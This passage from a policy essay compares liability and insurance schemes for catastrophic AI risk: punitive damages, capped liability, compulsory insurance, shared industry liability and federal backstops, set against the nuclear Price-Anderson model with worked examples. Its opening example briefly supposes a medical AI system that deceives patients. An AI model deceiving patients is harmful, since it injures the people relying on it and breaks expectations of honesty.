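*N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. *C_P* is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C_T* is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. *E_P* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the chance of this injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, *E_P* is 1. If they would cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, *E_P* is 0.2. *E_A* is the average of this measure across all compensable injuries.

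Suppose a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss from that catastrophe, *N*, is $10 billion. The system also causes $500 million of compensable harm, the amount expected, half through deception and half through ordinary software bugs.

| Injury | Compensation | Link to the catastrophe (*E_P*) | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient whom the system deceived | $2 million | 0.8 | $64 million |
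| Patient who got the wrong dose because of a bug | $2 million | 0.2 | $16 million |

Punitive damages for all the victims total $10 billion. A developer that had fixed half the bugs would have owed less compensation but the same total in punitive damages, because *N* would not have changed. It could have reduced the punitive damages only by making the catastrophe less likely or by preventing every compensable injury, so that nobody could sue.

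Weil suggests estimating *N* by testing a model for each route to catastrophe. If experts saw a 2% chance that a model could help someone start a pandemic, and a 1% chance that it would do so if able, a $10 trillion pandemic would add $2 billion to *N*. The sum across the tested routes would be a lower bound, since the testers might miss some. The estimate would have to rely on what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or released the model, not on the accident that followed.

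### Can courts estimate the link?

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts this approach because he expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc and to vary widely, given how little is known about the risks. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000 would cut the deceived patient's award from $64 million to $6.4 million. Injuries that reveal a catastrophic risk might also be hard to find. He argues that such a noisy signal could lead developers to spend money on lawyers instead of safety.

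Weil answers that a jury needn't find the one correct figure, only one that reasonable people could have reached. But reasonable people disagree about these risks by factors of ten or more. Anyone who wants to charge developers for catastrophic risk in advance, including an insurer or a government, has to estimate *N*. Weil's design also requires a jury to estimate, in each case, how closely the injury is linked to the catastrophe.

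*C_T* raises another problem. The formula uses expected harm, but Weil suggests that a court could use the harm a system actually did before its developer withdrew it. Suppose a system with the same *N* had a one in ten chance of causing $500 million of compensable harm and otherwise caused none. A court that used actual harm would award $10 billion in total, but only one time in ten, so the developer would expect to pay $1 billion for $10 billion of risk. If the court used expected harm, which is $50 million, the awards would total $100 billion. That is the right amount on average, but few developers could pay it. The rarer the revealing accidents are, the larger the awards must be, until they exceed what the developer can pay and it is judgment-proof again.

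In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that give no warning. Elsewhere he concedes that developers might prevent the small accidents that would serve as warnings without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He hopes that compulsory insurance would restrain developers who expect few such accidents. That works if the insurer expects more of them than the developer does, but if both expect few claims, the premium will be low and do little to restrain the developer.

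The law is also a barrier. American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and have never based them on a disaster that didn't happen. Trout thinks such awards may violate constitutional due process. Weil believes courts have the power to allow them, but that legislatures are more likely to do so. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first accident, whereas a court has to wait for a case.

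### A fee in place of damages

Trout proposes a high liability cap backed by compulsory insurance, but only for what he calls critical AI occurrences, which are events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of harm, the type of technical failure or the kind of threat, such as a biological weapon. The developer would be liable without fault, and victims could not sue anyone else. He would turn to the government for losses that private insurers can't carry.

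His government scheme would require every developer that uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model to buy an indemnity, a promise that the government will pay for a disaster. The developer would pay a fee for each training run. If experts put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from a run at 1 in 100,000, the fee would be $100 million. Because the developer pays beforehand, it has a reason to care about disasters that would leave nobody to sue.

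A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the probabilities in a yearly survey. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say, then earns a bonus if their own answer is more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of experts choose "1 in 10,000" but the average prediction was 15%, those who chose it earn a bonus. People who sincerely hold a view tend to think it more common than others do, so an honest answer has a good chance of being more common than predicted, as long as most others are honest too.

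Developers would still want to understate the risk to lower their fees. Trout suggests paying much larger bonuses, or ignoring a developer's answers when setting its own fee. The second remedy gives developers a reason to exaggerate the risks of their rivals' models, so he wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents. He acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Even if it produces honest opinions, they may be wrong about an event that has never happened.

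Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fee for ignoring how safely the operator ran its reactor, but his own fee could have the same fault. He recommends basing it on computing power, and his sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is for a model of a given size. Unless the survey also covered each developer's safeguards, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one with a model of the same size. The fee would still discourage companies from training very large models.

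Some of the money would go back into safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers, because each developer has least reason to fund research alone when it helps everyone. The government would add nothing to a project that received $4 million from one developer, but would add $12 million to a project that received $1 million from each of four developers.

### One insurer for the whole industry

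In his 2025 article, Trout focuses more on a specialised private insurer. He warns against making many companies buy small policies, with limits of around $100 million, for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for customers and, if the law allowed, exclude catastrophes, while the largest technology companies would insure themselves through captive insurers.

He would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover for a short list of catastrophic risks, with a limit of at least $2 billion. The policy could not exclude biological weapons, failures of critical infrastructure or harm from the widespread use of AI agents. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength and could not be a captive, which has no independent reason to question its owner's view of the risk. A cap on liability would be optional.

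Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover, for 6% to 10% of the limit a year. He expects nobody to sell cover much above $500 million. He therefore wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual, which would return any surplus to its members and could borrow their engineers. If they failed to, the government would threaten to create a joint underwriting association, which makes insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. At 10% of the limit, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

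Either arrangement would probably produce a monopoly, which would have more reason to fund safety research than competing insurers do. But Trout points out that under negligence, the monopoly could also hold claims down by keeping the industry's standards low, since courts tend to compare a company's conduct with common practice in its industry. This is one reason he prefers strict liability.

A mutual of five developers also couldn't spread risk as widely as a car insurer can. If the members had paid in equally, a $2 billion claim caused by one member's carelessness would cost each of them $400 million. Each member's reason to take care would have to come from inspections, risk-based premiums, or its liability above the policy limit.

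### Layers of cover and a federal backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a "coverage tower". Trout's employer led the report, and the co-authors include people at Anthropic, OpenAI, RAND and several insurance companies, though not all of them endorse every claim. According to the report, policies for businesses that use AI agents could reach limits in the billions by 2030, and a catastrophe costing the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed what they could pay.

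One proposal for larger disasters is to explore an industry mutual, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and a government backstop. Private insurers would cover the first losses, and governments would cover most of the largest. In return for the backstop, a government could demand security measures, disclosure and premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could produce, from its classified tests of how much a model helps with weapons or cyberattacks.

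Trout and colleagues worry about the wider economy as well as the victims. They estimate that the September 11 attacks cost about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lives and property. Fear caused much of the rest, and insurers added to the losses by suddenly withdrawing cover, which grounded flights and halted building projects. They warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output. That is a reason to arrange cover in advance, even if it doesn't make developers any safer.

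Allen, in his report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop and introduce it in stages. A national database of AI incidents would come first, because without data on losses Congress would be guessing at the terms. Federal money would then cover losses beyond what insurers and an industry-funded pool pay, as in nuclear power. He prefers this structure to the federal terrorism insurance programme created in 2002, which Trout and colleagues regard as a plain subsidy that may have encouraged carelessness.

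Allen describes the coverage tower as having an insurers' layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. These amounts resemble those that Trout and colleagues give for the nuclear scheme. Trout and colleagues call the proportions of their own tower illustrative, so the figures are better treated as placeholders.

He also wants the statute to set out in advance which failures count, how large the losses must be and who decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of roughly $1.4 billion.

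Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because a market will grow as it did for cyber insurance. Allen replies that if they are right, the government backstop will cost nothing because it will never have to pay out. But a backstop can affect behaviour before anyone claims on it. If it covers damages a developer could have paid itself, the developer has less reason to take care, as it would if it expected a bailout. Congress could avoid this by leaving the developer liable up to the full value of its assets or by charging it for the risk.

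### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes making AI companies collectively liable for catastrophic damages. If the company that caused a disaster could not pay in full, the others would owe the rest. This is meant to give companies a reason to watch one another, as the title of his shorter account, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests.

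This differs from a cap because the responsible company can still lose everything it owns. Its rivals' money goes to victims who would otherwise have received nothing from the industry. Trout and colleagues add that developers already share some of this risk, since a disaster at one would damage all their reputations.

The scheme's weakness is that a careful company may have to pay for a disaster it had no power to prevent. Developers guard their methods closely, so a company can't do much about what happens in a rival's laboratory. The scheme would work better if it gave companies a right to inspect one another, or made them join a mutual that could inspect on their behalf.

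### Could strict liability hurt the people it protects?

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld (2026) questions the strict liability on which Weil and Trout both rely. Many people already have health insurance and other cover for injuries. Under strict liability, AI companies would buy liability insurance for the same injuries and pass the cost on in prices. The public would pay for overlapping cover and could end up worse off even if accidents became less common.

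Suppose AI products cause $100 million of injuries a year that nobody can prove were due to negligence. Health insurers cover them, at an administrative cost of 20 cents for each dollar of injury. Strict liability cuts the injuries to $90 million but adds a dollar of legal and insurance costs for each remaining dollar of injury. The public then pays an extra $90 million to save $12 million in injuries and administrative costs. With these numbers, strict liability is worth having only if it prevents more than about 45% of the injuries.

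Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, takes the opposite position on physical injuries and would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all of them, regardless of fault. His reason is that health and disability insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products, so users have no financial reason to avoid those products.

Geistfeld's argument is also weaker for catastrophes than for everyday injuries. Victims of a pandemic or a power grid failure may never have bought anything from the developer, in which case they don't pay for its insurance through higher prices. Their own insurance may exclude the event, or their insurers may fail. Legal costs per dollar of compensation would probably be lower for one huge accident than for thousands of small ones, and even a modest reduction in the risk of a trillion-dollar loss is worth a great deal. His warning applies more to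 a broad strict liability rule for AI products than to a narrow one for disasters.

Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the liability standard for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. In 2024 he and two co-authors argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability should take the leading role because it directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

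### Protection in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing liability instead. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify developers that opt in. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. Certification would replace the threat of damages for those claims, so the design depends almost entirely on how strict the certifiers are.

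Allen supports a related proposal to license organisations that would verify AI systems and whose findings would carry weight in court. The non-profit Fathom developed the proposal and paid for his report. Weil objects that developers would shop around for a lenient verifier, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen answers that the state would license the verifiers and that the bills in two states would bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules address some conflicts of interest, but a verifier that depends on developers for its fees still has a reason to keep them happy.

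### A $50 billion AI accident

The following example applies three of the designs to one accident, using assumed amounts. A developer with $20 billion in assets does $50 billion of harm to third parties, and a court holds it liable for the whole amount. Four other developers each have $20 billion in assets. Under the uncapped designs, the developer must carry $2 billion of insurance. Under the capped design, the cap is $30 billion and the developer must insure all of it. Under shared liability, the other four developers split the unpaid damages equally. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

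| Design | Insurers pay | The developer pays | Other developers pay | Victims or the state bear | Developer's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil: strict liability, no cap | 2 | 20 | 0 | 28 | 20 |
| Trout: strict liability, high cap | 30 | only its premium | 0 | 20 | only its premium |
| Friedman: shared residual liability | 2 | 20 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

The punitive damages Weil proposes would not get the victims of this accident any more money, because the developer has already lost everything. Their only possible benefit would have been to make the developer more careful beforehand.

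The capped design raises $8 billion more for victims than the uncapped one, but it lets the developer keep its $20 billion. If care affected risk as it did in the $20 billion model, a developer with $20 billion at stake under the uncapped design would have a 0.1% chance of an accident each year. Under the capped design, the chance would be 0.07% if the premium fully reflected the developer's care, and 0.13% if the insurer detected only half of any change in risk. The insurer would have to detect two-thirds of any change to match the uncapped design.

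Insurers also probably would not sell a $30 billion policy. If an insurer had to keep the full amount available at a cost of 5% a year, it would need to charge $1.5 billion a year for a policy with average claims of about $20 million. The government could take the insurer's place more cheaply because it can borrow after a disaster. Taxpayers would then bear the whole $50 billion, minus any fees developers had paid.

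Shared liability is the only one of the three that pays the victims in full. Each of the four other developers would owe $7 billion. If the responsible developer had a 0.1% chance of such an accident each year, halving that risk would save each rival an average of $3.5 million a year. That is enough to pay for some inspectors, and about 400 times what a nuclear owner would save in the earlier example of owners watching one another. But if two of the rivals had only $2 billion each, the other two would owe $12 billion each.

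Under a layered backstop, insurers would pay $500 million, a pool funded equally by all five developers would pay $20 billion, and the government would pay the remaining $29.5 billion. If the law made the developer liable for nothing beyond its pool contribution, it would lose $4 billion, the same as each of its careful rivals, and its yearly chance of an accident would rise to 0.5%.

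## Where does the nuclear model fit frontier AI, and where does it not?

Several parts of the nuclear model could carry over to frontier AI with some changes: compulsory insurance, yearly proof that a firm can pay claims, and an industry pool. A liability cap is harder to justify, because AI developers have invested heavily without one. The nuclear model fits worst where nobody can trace the harm to one company, anyone can copy the AI model, or the loss has no upper bound.

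*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) examines four industries and calls civil nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because an accident in either field could cost more than the industry could pay. Trout also argues from the nuclear precedent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers nuclear power only a partial model. It cites a 2025 Financial Times report that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance.

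Kapoor objects that nuclear weapons are a poor comparison for AI because they involve centralised control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events. Kierans and colleagues reply that they are comparing AI with nuclear power stations. Much of the objection still applies, because a power station also has one operator and physical limits.

| Nuclear rule | Why it worked for reactors | Does the same hold for AI? |
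|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Private companies would not build without one | No, developers have invested without one |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurers sold a fixed amount and could inspect the plant | Partly, but little cover is on sale |
| Industry pool | Many members, and a regulator that checks they can pay | Partly, with few members of very unequal wealth |
| Channelling | One operator controls the site | Partly, until others modify or copy the model |
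| Strict liability after a severe release | Instruments can measure radiation | Only if a law first defines an AI catastrophe |
| Premiums that reflect safety | Reactor designs change slowly | Mostly no |
| Licensing | The regulator can close a plant | No, not in the United States |
| Treaties | The accident happens in one identifiable place | Often no |
| Government help above the pool | Damage has a rough physical limit | Not for the worst losses |

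### Did developers need a cap?

Congress capped nuclear liability in 1957 because companies had said they would not build reactors without a cap. According to the Congressional Research Service, the nuclear industry still considers liability limits a prerequisite for any new American reactor. AI developers have never had a cap, but Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, and it sold shares to the public after warning that its insurance might not cover a catastrophe. Congress therefore doesn't need a cap to get the AI industry started.

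However, developers made these investments under current law, which often makes it hard for victims to prove negligence or causation. They might invest less under strict liability with compulsory insurance. Trout also suggests that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize. If he is right, heavy investment doesn't show that developers have weighed the possible losses correctly.

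A legislature could still offer a cap as part of a bargain. Reactor owners accepted compulsory insurance and later gave up some legal defences, and AI developers might stop opposing similar duties in return for a cap. But a legislature can impose those duties without a cap, so the reason to offer one here is that it might help them pass, not that it would make AI safer.

### What insurers need

Insurers may need a limit even if developers don't, which is part of Trout's defense of his cap. But policy limits already protect nuclear insurers from truly catastrophic losses, as Trout notes in his later article. In 1957 they would have owed at most about $60 million per accident, with or without a cap on the owner's liability.

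A policy limit doesn't protect an insurer from having to pay out on many policies after the same accident. An insurer that sold a $50 million policy to an AI developer and $10 million policies to 200 of its customers could owe $2.05 billion after a single failure. A cap on the developer's liability would not reduce the $2 billion owed under the customers' policies.

Nuclear insurers avoid most of this problem because ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a dedicated nuclear policy covers claims from the public. Lawmakers could do the same for AI by requiring a dedicated policy for catastrophes and letting other policies exclude them. But they would have to secure enough dedicated cover first, or the exclusions would take away cover that some victims have now.

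Trout and colleagues credit the nuclear backstop with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market. This is hard to reconcile with the 1957 scheme, in which the government's coverage began where the insurers' policy ended and so didn't reduce what they owed. The backstop may have helped indirectly by persuading utilities to build reactors, since insurers had none to insure until then.

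Terrorism insurance is a closer model for an AI fault that triggers thousands of policies, because government schemes cover part of the insurers' own losses. Allen cites Pool Re, which Britain set up in 1993 after a bombing campaign drove commercial reinsurers out of the market.

### Five members instead of 95

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the industry pool. After an accident, their owners could owe about $158 million per reactor, or $15.0 billion in total. Five AI developers paying $158 million each would raise only $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion.

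The difference is smaller than it looks because some companies own many reactors. A company with 20 reactors would owe about $3.2 billion, slightly more than each AI developer would, and could spread the payments over seven years. On the same schedule, each developer would pay at most about $470 million a year.

Members of a smaller pool have a stronger reason to watch each other. Suppose one member has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that exhausts the $15 billion pool. Halving that chance would save each other member an average of $1.5 million a year in a pool of five, but only about $79,000 in a pool of 95 equal members. Reddy argues that reactor owners created their inspection institute partly because one owner's negligence could cost them all money. But their maximum premium was then only $5 million per reactor, so fear that another accident would close the whole industry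 is a better explanation. In an AI pool, the payments could be large enough to give members a reason to inspect each other.

Inspections would be harder to arrange, though. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they would resist letting a rival's engineers into their laboratories. Five companies could also agree more easily than dozens to inspect one another leniently. An independent inspector, paid by the pool, would reduce both problems.

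A small pool is also less likely to pay in full. The developer that caused the accident may be bankrupt, and if it paid nothing, the other four would have to pay $3.75 billion each to cover its share. If the owner of one reactor failed to pay, the nuclear pool would lose only about 1% of its money. A catastrophe might also damage confidence in every AI company just when the payments were due.

Equal shares would be a poor choice because the members differ so much in size. A $3 billion payment is about 2% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September 2026, but it exceeds the total assets of a start-up with $2 billion. Lawmakers could instead base each member's share on its revenue or computing power, and collect part of it in advance.

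An AI pool would also need a rule for who belongs. Every large American reactor needs a licence, so none can stay out of the nuclear pool. An AI pool of five leading developers would leave out companies that match their models a few months later. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re estimates that Chinese developers are roughly six months behind American ones, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

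### One source or several

A radiation release comes from a site or shipment for which one operator is responsible, but an AI accident may involve the company that developed the model, another that built a product on it, and a criminal who misused the product.

The nuclear comparison can still hold when a criminal causes the harm. Nuclear insurance covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage, and Tran notes that the treaties hold operators liable even after a terrorist attack. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should likewise remain responsible when other people misuse their systems.

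A bigger difference is that harm is harder to trace to an AI model than to a nuclear plant. Instruments can trace a radiation release to a plant, although they can't show which later cancers it caused. If a terrorist makes a pathogen with a model's help, investigators may never learn whether that help made a difference. Channelling doesn't solve this problem, because it only determines which company pays once an AI system has been shown to have caused the harm.

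Reddy suggests transparency requirements, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and legal presumptions in favour of victims. For example, a court could presume causation if the developer's records showed that its model gave substantial help, which would require someone to have kept those records. The developer could rebut the presumption by proving that the criminal would have succeeded anyway.

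Lawmakers would also have to choose which company pays. Trout chooses the model's developer, citing research that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially when a model acts on its own or its users know little about it. Tran doubts that anyone can identify the right company to hold liable in such a fragmented industry, and describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's responsibility is relatively clear, but Meta's is not. Tran also worries that small companies couldn't bear the liability. That concern is a reason to direct claims to the model's developer, as Trout proposes.

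Exclusive liability would, however, weaken other companies' reasons to take care. Suppose a business using a model can spend $1 million a year on a filter that cuts the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The filter prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. If only the developer is liable, the business saves $1 million by switching the filter off, unless the developer can detect this or recover its losses from the business. Germany and Austria contested channelling during the drafting of the Paris Convention, and Tran notes that it can let negligent companies escape responsibility. Letting the developer recover money from a careless business would answer part of that concern without making victims sue several companies.

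### Models that anyone can copy

A reactor stays where its owner built it, so inspectors can visit it and a regulator can shut it down. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can also correct a fault or block a criminal from using it, but it loses that control if it publishes the model for anyone to download. Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works for Hugging Face, warn that nobody can easily recall or patch an open model that turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

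The insurer of a published model would face claims from every copy, including copies whose users had removed the safeguards, and those claims could arrive years after the developer had stopped paying premiums. One solution is a single premium at release, based on what the model could do without its safeguards. A university or small company might not be able to afford it, and outsiders would then lose a chance to study the model's safety. Charging the premium only for models with demonstrated dangerous capabilities would limit this problem. It would still miss foreign developers that published their models from countries without a similar rule.

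### Risks that change with each model

Reddy says nuclear insurers could estimate risk because reactor designs were fairly stable, physics limited how reactors could fail, and past incidents provided data. AI developers replace their models quickly, and there is no record of catastrophic AI accidents to learn from. As AI Frontiers points out, past losses are a good guide only when the future resembles the past. The 94 operating American reactors add 94 reactor-years of experience every year. Five AI developers would need almost 19 years to gain 94 developer-years, and their models would have changed many times by then.

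Nuclear insurers may have known less about the risk than their record suggests. Trout calls their business a successful example of pricing a rare and severe risk, citing its profits and the effort insurers put into assessing each site. But profits are weak evidence of accurate pricing when accidents are so rare. If each of 94 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year, there would be a 69% chance of no severe accidents in 40 years. At 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 96%. Insurers would probably have made money in both cases, despite the tenfold difference in risk.

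AI insurers could also begin with low policy limits and inspections, but they would need better tests. Gallagher Re argues that standard benchmarks, which measure a model's accuracy on fixed datasets, are poorly suited to insurance. Allen reports that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers use to judge whether a risk is insurable: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and the insurer's ability to see what its customer is doing. Lawmakers could do most about the last, for instance by giving the insurer a right to inspect.

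### No licence to lose

A nuclear owner that ignores its insurer or its peers can lose its licence, but no American agency can refuse a developer permission to train a model. The proposal to let the federal government suspend dangerous work has not become law. Trout himself lists a constant threat of regulatory action as one of the conditions that made self-regulation work in nuclear power.

Kierans and colleagues propose that a federal body certify developers' safety practices. They argue that the Price-Anderson Act shows how a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt rigorous standards voluntarily. The nuclear record doesn't support this, because reactor owners have always needed a licence and did not earn their cap by volunteering for stricter rules. A cap would also be a weak reward for many developers, since a $10 billion cap is worth almost nothing to a company with $2 billion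 in assets. The companies least able to pay for an accident would therefore have the least reason to seek certification.

The nuclear regulator's powers also apply before a plant starts operating. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, where outside regulators can't see them. An AI regulator or insurer that looked only at released products could therefore miss some of the most dangerous work.

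Legal powers alone are not enough. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts despite formal compliance.

### Victims in many countries

Under the nuclear treaties, claims normally go to the courts of the country where the accident happened. An AI accident may not happen in any single country. A company in one country might train a model that runs on servers in a second and causes harm in 30 others. Each country's courts could apply different rules on fault and compensation, and a victim might struggle to enforce a judgment abroad.

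Nuclear countries took decades to reach even partial agreement on liability. The Paris and Vienna systems operated separately until the late 1980s, so an accident in a Paris country did not automatically create liability for damage in a Vienna country. Tran adds that countries with little or no nuclear power questioned why they should help pay for accidents at larger and riskier foreign plants. China still belongs to neither system.

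Similar arguments would arise over AI, which a few countries develop and almost all use. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make agreement harder, and warns that insurance minimums as high as those in the Paris Convention could exclude countries with little capital or weak insurance markets. As a first step, a country where major developers are based could, without a treaty, let foreign victims claim against those developers and their insurance on the same terms as its own citizens.

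### Losses with no upper bound

A reactor contains a limited amount of radioactive material, which puts a rough limit on the damage it can do. Fukushima has cost the public more than $90 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario, not a forecast, from Trout and colleagues in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion of direct losses. The nuclear scheme's $15.5 billion of insurance and premiums would pay less than a sixth of those losses.

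In some AI scenarios the harm is far larger, and a cap can exclude most of the expected harm from the developer's liability. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 billion of harm and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $2 trillion. The expected harm is $220 million, of which $200 million comes from the larger accident. With a $20 billion cap, the developer's expected payment is only $22 million, even if it can always pay up to the cap.

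Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that liability and insurance stop working if AI wipes out humanity, since nobody would be left to sue or be paid. Only measures that apply beforehand, such as a fee or a rule against training the system, could influence the developer.

For catastrophes that leave survivors, *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a framework like Price-Anderson. Tran objects that public money would cover the losses of companies that keep the profits, and that AI is less clearly a public good than vaccination or renewable energy. Trout and colleagues point out that the nuclear scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. But the government has never had to pay for a large reactor accident, so the surplus doesn't show that the fees it charged covered the risk.

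### Parts that lawmakers could adopt separately

Lawmakers could copy several nuclear rules without also capping liability. They could require AI developers to buy as much catastrophe cover as insurers will sell on reasonable terms. The nuclear version of this requirement began at about $60 million and is now $500 million, so an AI version could also start small and grow with the insurance market. Lawmakers could also require each developer to prove every year that it could pay a set amount, which would work even if insurers sold almost no cover.

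Other useful rules apply after an accident. A single court could hear all the claims, insurers could pay emergency expenses before anyone proved fault, and developers could lose certain defences. These rules need a clear definition of the accidents they cover and someone to decide whether an accident qualifies. Allen wants Congress to settle both in advance.

An industry pool would take more preparation because it would need a membership rule that new developers couldn't easily escape, shares that members could afford, and a right to inspect members. Trout points out that the mutual that insures nuclear plants requires its members to join the industry's inspection institute. An AI insurer could enforce inspections by setting the same condition, but developers could ignore it unless the law required them to have insurance.

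Channelling depends even more on the other rules. If a law made the developer exclusively liable before the developer had enough insurance or assets to cover the damage, victims would lose their claims against other companies and might get little in return.
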